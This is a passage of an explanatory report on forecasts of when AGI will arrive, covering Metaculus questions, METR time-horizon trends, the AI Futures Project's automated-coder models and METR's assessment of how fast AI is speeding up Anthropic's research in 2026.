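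The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' 8%. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Under the stronger assumption that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts' forecast rose above 50%, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Evidence that AI could beat people at day-long research tasks made little difference to either group, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

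Both groups thought a threefold acceleration before 2029 would be unlikely even once AI had beaten human researchers at month-long projects, partly because the deadline leaves little time for any speed-up to show. But the answers suggest that someone can expect automated research within a few years and still not expect AGI until well into the 2030s or later.

The two groups disagreed far more about consequences. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. It exists partly because the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split.

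With so few participants, the medians could easily have come out differently. Individual answers to several questions differed by factors of a thousand or more, and METR calls the results only suggestive. The experts also weren't representative of AI researchers, as only one had a doctorate in computer science.

### Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone forecast and records each person's accuracy. It has asked about AGI since 2020, in two questions with around 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters. One of them, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can pass a text-only Turing test, use some common sense to resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the American SAT, and learn to play the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Current systems handle the language and mathematics easily, so the date probably depends on when somebody runs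 the remaining tests on one system.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a harder standard. It also requires a single system, which must pass four tests, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI. The first is a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the system as a machine. The system must also assemble a model car, to show robotic skill, and score highly on both MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, and APPS, a collection of programming problems.

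Both forecasts have moved a long way, sometimes earlier and sometimes later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a career-advice charity, describe the early forecasts. Most of the others come from saved copies of the forecasting site's pages. The brackets give the interquartile range, from the date with 25% cumulative probability to the date with 75%.

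| Reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 | The Decoder; 80,000 Hours |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | Metaculus |
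| February 2026 | | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | Metaculus |

Between December 2024 and June 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved 18 months later, but in all three readings from that period it was almost exactly two years away. If an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each month, its median date should move later as time passes, so the move needn't mean that anyone had become more sceptical. The change in the other question during 2025 is harder to explain this way. Its median was about five years away in February and more than seven and a half in October, so forecasters must have lowered their expectations.

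Others did the same. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks published AGI dates, found that most of the forecasters it follows moved later during 2025, and that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The Metaculus crowd took longer to bring its date forward. In June its date for weakly general AI was still later than it had been the previous October, and the sharp move earlier appears only in the autumn reading. That reading is out of date because it predates November 2026, when many forecasters brought their dates forward in response to a report by METR. Mowshowitz thought most of them should have done so months before.

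Despite these swings, the median date for the first general AI system has been less than ten years away in every reading since February 2025, which makes AGI within ten years "likely" each time. The latest upper quartile falls in October 2036, so the chance within ten years is about 75%. In October 2025 it was between 50% and 75%, probably nearer 50%. This forecast also has no condition like LEAP's. In February 2025 it gave only a 1.7% chance to dates after 2199, while LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that there would be no agreement on AGI before 2100.

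How informative this is about AGI depends on the four tests, which 80,000 Hours criticises as both too hard and too easy. They are too hard because they include robotics, which lags behind the rest of the field and isn't needed for remote work, and too easy because none of them requires long stretches of independent work or new scientific ideas. A system could pass all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs, or it could do those jobs and fail to build the car. Neither milestone includes the other, so the rule that a harder milestone can't be more likely than an easier one can't be used to compare their probabilities.

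Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and those who answer questions about AGI tend to be unusually interested in AI. 80,000 Hours cites two forecasts that suggest how much this could matter. In 2022, 33 superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the same definition and gave a 25% chance by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group with an excellent forecasting record and much more knowledge of AI, gave about 28% by 2030. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts must explain some of the 18-year difference, but Samotsvety's closer interest in AI probably explains some too, either because its members were better informed or because of selection.

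The Metaculus forecasts don't fit together well, either. A third question is how long after weakly general AI the first superintelligence will arrive, and the median answer in October 2026 was 28 months. Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and only 357 people answered the third question. Superintelligence could also conceivably arrive before a robot that can assemble a model car. More likely, most people answered each question without checking it against the others, much as AI Impacts' respondents did with tasks and occupations.

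The latest lower quartile for weakly general AI, 23 September 2026, is also odd because it was more than a month in the past at the time of the reading. Some forecasters may think that an existing system qualifies and will later be recognized as qualifying. Others have probably not returned to update their forecasts. They have little reason to, because *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) stays open until 2200 if nothing qualifies, so a forecaster may wait decades for a score.

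One other market has clear criteria, which it copies from the harder Metaculus question. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *When will the first general AI system be devised* shows an expected date of 2036. This is a mean, which a few bets on the 2080s pull later than the median, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with 2030. The figure is also undated, which makes it weak evidence for a forecast that has moved by more than two years since February.

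Differences in timing explain little of the gap between LEAP's 15% and Metaculus's 75%. In February 2026, two months before LEAP's survey, the Metaculus median was already 2033. Most of the gap must come from the different definitions and the choice of people. Nobody has put both questions to both groups, so how much each contributes is unknown. LEAP's figure is easier to use because its milestone is harder than AGI as defined here. The panel's answers therefore imply a chance of AGI by late 2036 of at least about 15%, and perhaps much more. Metaculus's 75% shows that a large crowd strongly interested in AI expects rapid progress on four particular tests. It would make AGI "likely" only for someone who believes that a system able to pass those tests could also do most people's jobs.

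## Forecasts built from capability trends

Some forecasters start from measurements of how fast AI systems are improving instead of from opinions. They choose a level of ability that would count as a milestone and calculate when the trend will reach it. The method goes back to a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. The method's main advantage is that anyone can change one assumption and see how far the date moves. Most such forecasts now draw on METR's time horizon. The best known come from the AI Futures Project, whose members moved their dates later during 2025 and much earlier during 2026.

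### How METR measures a time horizon

AI systems soon get near-perfect scores on any single benchmark, so one benchmark can't show a long trend. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, mostly from software engineering, and ranked them by how long they take skilled people, as described in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The easiest are 66 single steps that a software developer finishes in 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest in the original study were research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR has since added longer tasks, up to about 30 hours. The people it timed knew the field but not the project, so an employee who had worked on the code for years would often be faster.

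METR fits a logistic curve to each AI system's results on the tasks. If a task takes a person t hours, the curve gives the system's chance of success as 1/(1 + (t/h)^k). Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance is 1/2, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which (t/h)^k equals 1/4.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 horizons of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. Those two points imply a gentle slope, with a k of about 0.53. The curve gives the model a 41% chance of completing a 28-hour task and a 21% chance of completing a month of work (about 167 hours), although METR has no tasks that long to check the curve against.

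A time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an AI system can work alone. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model fails about half of the tasks that take a person that long, and it may finish the others in a fraction of the time.

### Extending the trend to a month of work

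In 2019 GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. GPT-4 reached five minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025. In May 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its own test tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Mythos's 80% horizon, 3 hours and 6 minutes, is within the range METR can measure.

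METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Its revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, shows a doubling every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and every three months for those from 2025 alone. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026 about the revision, adopts a doubling time of 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It checks this against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks and isn't limited to coding. The ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024.

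The table extends the four-month and seven-month rates from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A month of work is about ten times as long as 16 hours, so reaching it takes 3.4 more doublings, or 13.5 months at the faster rate and nearly 24 at the slower one.

| Task length and success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% | May 2027 | March 2028 |
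| One month, 80% | March 2028 | August 2029 |
| One working year, 50% | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| One working year, 80% | May 2029 | September 2031 |

For month-long tasks, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by about as much as lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven. For year-long tasks, the longer doubling time delays the 50% date by 21 months, while requiring 80% success at the faster rate adds only nine. Every date in the table still falls well before 2036, so anyone who doubts that AGI will arrive within ten years must expect the trend to slow far below its historical rate, or think that a system could do year-long tasks of this kind and still not be AGI.

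*METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies were rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep increasing that share for long. But the earlier gains would remain. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would be about ten times longer than if they had doubled every seven months, which would put them two years ahead of the old trend. Even with the slowdown, the essay's median forecast for AGI was about three years away.

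The 80% results give some reason for caution about the faster trend. Todd had expected Mythos to reach around 6 hours at 80% and called this the number to watch for signs of acceleration, but METR measured about half that.

### What the tasks leave out

Second Thoughts disagreed in 2025 with the many readers who took METR's trend to mean AGI within five years. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they don't require working with other people. METR rated how "messy" its longer tasks were on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar trends for its tidier and messier tasks, but all of those tasks were in the tidier half of the scale.

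The suite also omits kinds of work at which current systems are weak and may be improving more slowly. Second Thoughts compares this to solar panels and wind turbines, which both get cheaper as production grows, though solar panels get cheaper faster.

Horizons vary widely even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer than METR's on large programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check. It estimates that the horizon is a half to a third as long as METR's on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. A model with a 16-hour horizon on METR's suite could then have a horizon of about two months on the first kind of task and less than a day on the second.

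A fixed gap of that size makes little difference to the date, because dividing the horizon by three adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month rate. A difference in growth rates would matter far more. If the 80% horizon on ordinary work starts at a third of METR's figure and doubles only once a year, AI would reach year-long tasks in early 2037 instead of May 2029. Redwood Research saw no rapid growth in the gap, but Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's and Google's own data show it widening.

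### From a time horizon to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project uses a model rather than a trend line alone, because it wants a date for a milestone and expects AI to speed up its own development. A forecaster first chooses the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The model then estimates how much effective compute (a measure that counts bigger computers and better algorithms together) that horizon requires, by extending the relation between the two in past systems. Next, it projects when effective compute will reach that level, including AI's growing contribution to research. It repeats the calculation many times, with parameters drawn from the ranges the forecaster considers plausible, to produce a probability curve.

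The choice of horizon is the weakest step. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also describe strong disagreement about whether the trend is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Todd gives the usual argument for a superexponential trend. Once an AI system can plan and correct its own errors over several weeks, it should be able to do so over several months as well, so later doublings require fewer new skills. One of his readers objected that a junior developer who can build a major feature over a few weeks isn't necessarily as good as a senior one at guiding a huge project for years.

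A simplified calculation shows how much the forecast depends on whether doubling times shrink. Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months. Starting from 3.1 hours at 80% success, this superexponential curve reaches a one-year horizon after 25 months, while an exponential with constant four-month doublings takes 37. If an Automated Coder needs a 100-year horizon instead, the exponential takes another 27 months but the superexponential only eight. A wrong guess about the required horizon can therefore move the date by years if growth is exponential, but matters much less if it is superexponential.

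### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 the group added two alternatives to the time horizon. It prefers coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. With those estimates, the amount above 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder. The other rows of the table change one of his numbers at a time.

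| Assumption | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | March 2030 |

The evidence is consistent with most of these values. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. An experiment by METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's employees probably exaggerate, but argue that the doubling time is still about right unless the exaggeration has grown.

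A survey that METR (2026) published in May casts doubt on the assumption of exponential growth. Respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. By their estimates, the amount above 1 doubled about every seven months in the first year, but would take 20 months to double at the second year's pace. At that pace it would not reach 19 until mid-2033. This doesn't refute the model, because value isn't the same as speed and people may be bad at forecasting their own productivity. METR also suspects that the highest estimates were too high, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group.

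The other new method uses revenue. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. The model extends this relation until revenue reaches the level the forecaster would expect of a company with an Automated Coder. That level is a guess, and revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company devotes to customers. The project expects revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year.

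All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But they aren't independent, because each author chose the parameters for all three. The group admits it may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results while choosing.

### How the authors' dates have moved

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. At the time, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. By the end of the year, their forecasts had moved further out. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported this as a delay and quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate as "around 2030". The AI Futures Project stressed in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it couldn't confidently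 predict any particular year.

Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 covers what the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His probability curve peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, but its 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. A lognormal curve with that median and upper end gives roughly a 75% chance of TED-AI by late 2036. That leaves about a one-in-four chance that AGI would take longer than ten years, even in a forecast by one of the best-known advocates of early dates.

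The next table shows the medians for an Automated Coder, with 80% intervals in brackets where the authors published them.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

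Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for the April change. New models had kept to the faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, this change alone moves the date six months earlier. It reflects his judgement of one model more than it reflects any trend.

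Forecasters use their judgement again after the model has run. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defends this practice because forecasters have to weigh arguments that no model includes, such as whether current systems lack common sense or the ability to keep learning. In August, Halstead got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model, and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland made his dates later to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved his one month earlier because progress was running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, according to an update to Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

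The intervals differ far more than the medians. A lognormal curve through Lifland's median and the upper end of his interval gives about a 30% chance that no company will have an Automated Coder by late 2036. Since August, the group's forecasts have all assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would raise that chance.

### The November 2026 update

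The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the report.

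Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, Kokotajlo's curve had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. He had also put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. Lifland's median for that milestone had been around 2030, according to Mowshowitz, but has since moved to 2027. All the authors now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

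They reached these forecasts by comparing several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
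| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods use information about one company over one year. The earliest date also depends on other assumptions. Keeping only the runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the median later, because most runs that reached 1.7 by November were growing faster than that.

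The estimate of 1.7 is uncertain. If overall progress were only 1.3 times as fast, which is still within METR's range, AI's contribution would be a speedup of about 1.2 times. Todd had arrived at 1.2 in the spring by assuming that AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive and that a shortage of computing power limited how much this helped. With Kokotajlo's parameters at the time, the AI Futures model put the start of an intelligence explosion about two years after that point, which would be late 2028 counting from November 2026.

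If the relation between productivity and progress in Todd's figures holds, AI would have to make researchers about four times as productive to speed up progress by a factor of 1.7. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain in April, but Todd and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought this far too high. Either the employees were closer to the truth than Todd and Greenblatt, AI has become much more helpful since April, or METR's estimate is too high.

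The authors published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They tried to work out why their August model had been wrong but couldn't reach a firm answer. Mowshowitz, who thought the new dates somewhat too early, pointed out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the forecast date of an event by a lot.

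### From automated coding to AGI

Automating coding alone would speed up research by a limited amount. Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it 20 times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the team works only 1.9 times as fast. For a larger speedup, AI also needs research taste, which the AI Futures model treats separately.

Fully automated research might speed up progress less than the number of automated researchers would suggest. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two obstacles. A fixed supply of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but thinks developers could plausibly work around them, since better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. The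 AI Futures Project added training time to its model in August, which lowered the model's estimate of how likely very fast progress is after an Automated Coder.

The last step, to all other cognitive work, has the least evidence. No trend shows how long an AI company would take to get from automated coding to TED-AI. Halstead therefore limited the lag in his simulations. Each simulation had an equal chance of a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, and a quarter of them had a minimum of six months. These limits are reasonable guesses, but different ones would give different dates for TED-AI from the same coding data.

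The final table shows how much the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 depends on the lag between an Automated Coder and AGI. It assumes that the lag follows a wide lognormal distribution (σ = 1).

| Median lag | Automated Coder in January 2027 | In January 2029 | In January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 89% | 84% | 76% |
| 8 years | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| 15 years | 34% | 26% | 18% |

Whether AGI within ten years is likely depends more on how long AGI takes to follow automated coding than on when coding is automated. Delaying the Automated Coder by four years lowers the chance of AGI in that period by 13 to 20 points, while raising the median lag between the Automated Coder and AGI from 3 years to 15 lowers it by more than 50. Yet most of the work on trend models, including nearly all of the revisions in 2026, has gone into dating the automation of coding and research. Someone who expects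 a lag of about three years should call AGI within ten years likely even if coding isn't automated until 2031, while someone who expects a 15-year lag should call it only possible even if an Automated Coder arrives this coming January.

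## Measurements inside AI companies

In November 2026, data from inside three AI companies seemed to support opposite conclusions about how fast AI is taking over its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers use AI. Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, using figures from OpenAI and Google, that AI reliably completes only real research tasks that take a person a few minutes. The AI Futures Project based its November update on METR's estimate. If Naam is right, the benchmark trend behind many other forecasts greatly overstates what AI can do at work.

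### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, estimates of how much more efficient the company's algorithms had become, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews, which left out the most sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

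The main result is based on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic hasn't put the brakes on AI") explains. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

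Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out a possibility that the released ones left open, that Mythos was a single jump and the pace of progress otherwise hadn't changed. However, a handful of models over a few months is a short record. A single jump worth six months of progress would bring later milestones forward by six months, while a lasting doubling of the pace would halve the wait for them, so a milestone 20 years away would be only ten years away.

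The confidence interval covers only the statistical noise in one version of the analysis. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it tried other reasonable choices, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

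The estimate divides Anthropic's later rate of progress by its earlier rate, so it would be inflated if the earlier rate was understated or unusually slow. If the true earlier rate was a third higher than the index shows, the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4. METR itself warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been abnormally slow. Naam adds that much of the company's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with competitors, which can't keep speeding it up once it has caught up.

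### What sped it up

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It had Anthropic's compute figures for many areas of training, so it could check directly whether growth had sped up, while outsiders have to estimate this. The speedup would also have had to be very large. Suppose training compute used to grow fourfold a year, this growth explained all of the earlier progress, and each fourfold increase adds the same number of points to the index. For scores to rise 1.9 times as fast, compute would have had to grow about fourteenfold a year (4^1.9). If compute explained only part of the earlier progress, it would have had to grow even faster.

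The remaining possible causes include more staff, more computing power for experiments, better ideas and AI itself. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, which would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in its estimate. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. This new training method could have sped up progress even if AI had done none of the research. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which finds that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears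 to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. The analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed, so it doesn't contradict METR's 80%, but it makes a lower figure easier to believe.

Before the study, METR's staff had reasons to doubt that they would find a doubling. Each further improvement usually takes more research than the last, and progress has long depended on growing compute, so a large acceleration without faster compute growth requires a remarkable increase in something else. METR makes this argument in a text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (roughly, "AI development is advancing ever faster"). It then reports that most of the staff on the project came to believe in the doubling anyway, though some still disagreed. Their change of mind suggests that the internal evidence was fairly strong, but few people outside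 METR and Anthropic can check it.

### The missing evidence

In exchange for access, METR let Anthropic redact anything in the report that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might hold back further progress. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The published index results are therefore only part of the evidence, and readers can't tell whether the rest would persuade them.

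Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

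Anthropic's previous publication on the subject is a reason to read that analysis carefully. In its public risk report in August, the company estimated that AI sped up research by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR saw, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above two, but more likely that its estimate was too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

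Later assessments may be easier to check. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

### Twelve times as productive

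In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and making individuals faster doesn't make the company faster by the same factor.

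A simple check suggests the answers are much too high. If Todd's relation between productivity and progress holds for larger gains, making researchers 12 times as productive would make progress 2.6 times as fast. METR's figures imply that AI has made it only about 1.7 times as fast.

Even the fourfold gain that employees reported in April is a stronger claim than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one meaning, which is that the company would be just as well off with no AI help if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Someone who saves most of an afternoon on one program may answer "four" without meaning this. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only about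 1.6 times. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI tools. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines doesn't account for the quality of the code.

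Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code still implies more than twice as much research. Such an argument can rest on a common economic model in which output grows in proportion to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding was a third of the work, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or 2, times the output. If it was a quarter, the output is 1.7 times as large. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much and does as much as it did before AI, which is hard to verify when AI writes most of the code. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

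### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Naam's evidence comes from the results of real requests to AI. In September, OpenAI published the monthly share of its internal research tasks that AI completed successfully from January to July, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period alongside its Gemini Argon model. In November, OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method.

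Naam uses these to calculate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools.

Todd compares these figures with what benchmark trends imply. On METR's tests, the 80% time horizon has doubled with about every five-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model's index score can be used to estimate its horizon when nobody has measured it. This method gives roughly nine hours, compared with OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes (33 times as long), and roughly six hours, compared with Google's figure of nine minutes (41 times as long). Todd used Anthropic's internal index in the same way to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. All of these estimates exceed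 the longest 80% horizon METR has measured, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

Known differences between benchmarks and office work could explain most of the rest. The people METR timed were new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the area might be up to ten times faster. Nine benchmark hours could therefore be less than one hour of work for the employee who made the request. Real requests are also messier. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed such tests. Redwood Research similarly estimates that horizons on typical AI company work are a half to a third as long as METR's. A factor of ten for familiarity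 and three for messiness would give a gap of 30.

A fixed gap of that size is only about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent benchmark rate. More importantly, Naam claims the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

Four months is too short a period to distinguish a fast trend from a slow one. If the horizon was 16 minutes in October, it should have been 8 minutes in June with a doubling time of four months, or about 13 minutes with a doubling time of one year. These differ by only five minutes, and Naam's correction for bad requests is uncertain.

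The choice of tasks could also hide progress. Once researchers learn that a model can handle hour-long repairs, they may start giving it the harder hour-long jobs they used to do themselves. The success rate for hour-long tasks could then stay flat while the model improved. The data could also exaggerate progress if researchers learned to avoid requests that tend to fail. Benchmarks don't have this problem because every model gets the same tasks.

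### Fast research with unreliable AI

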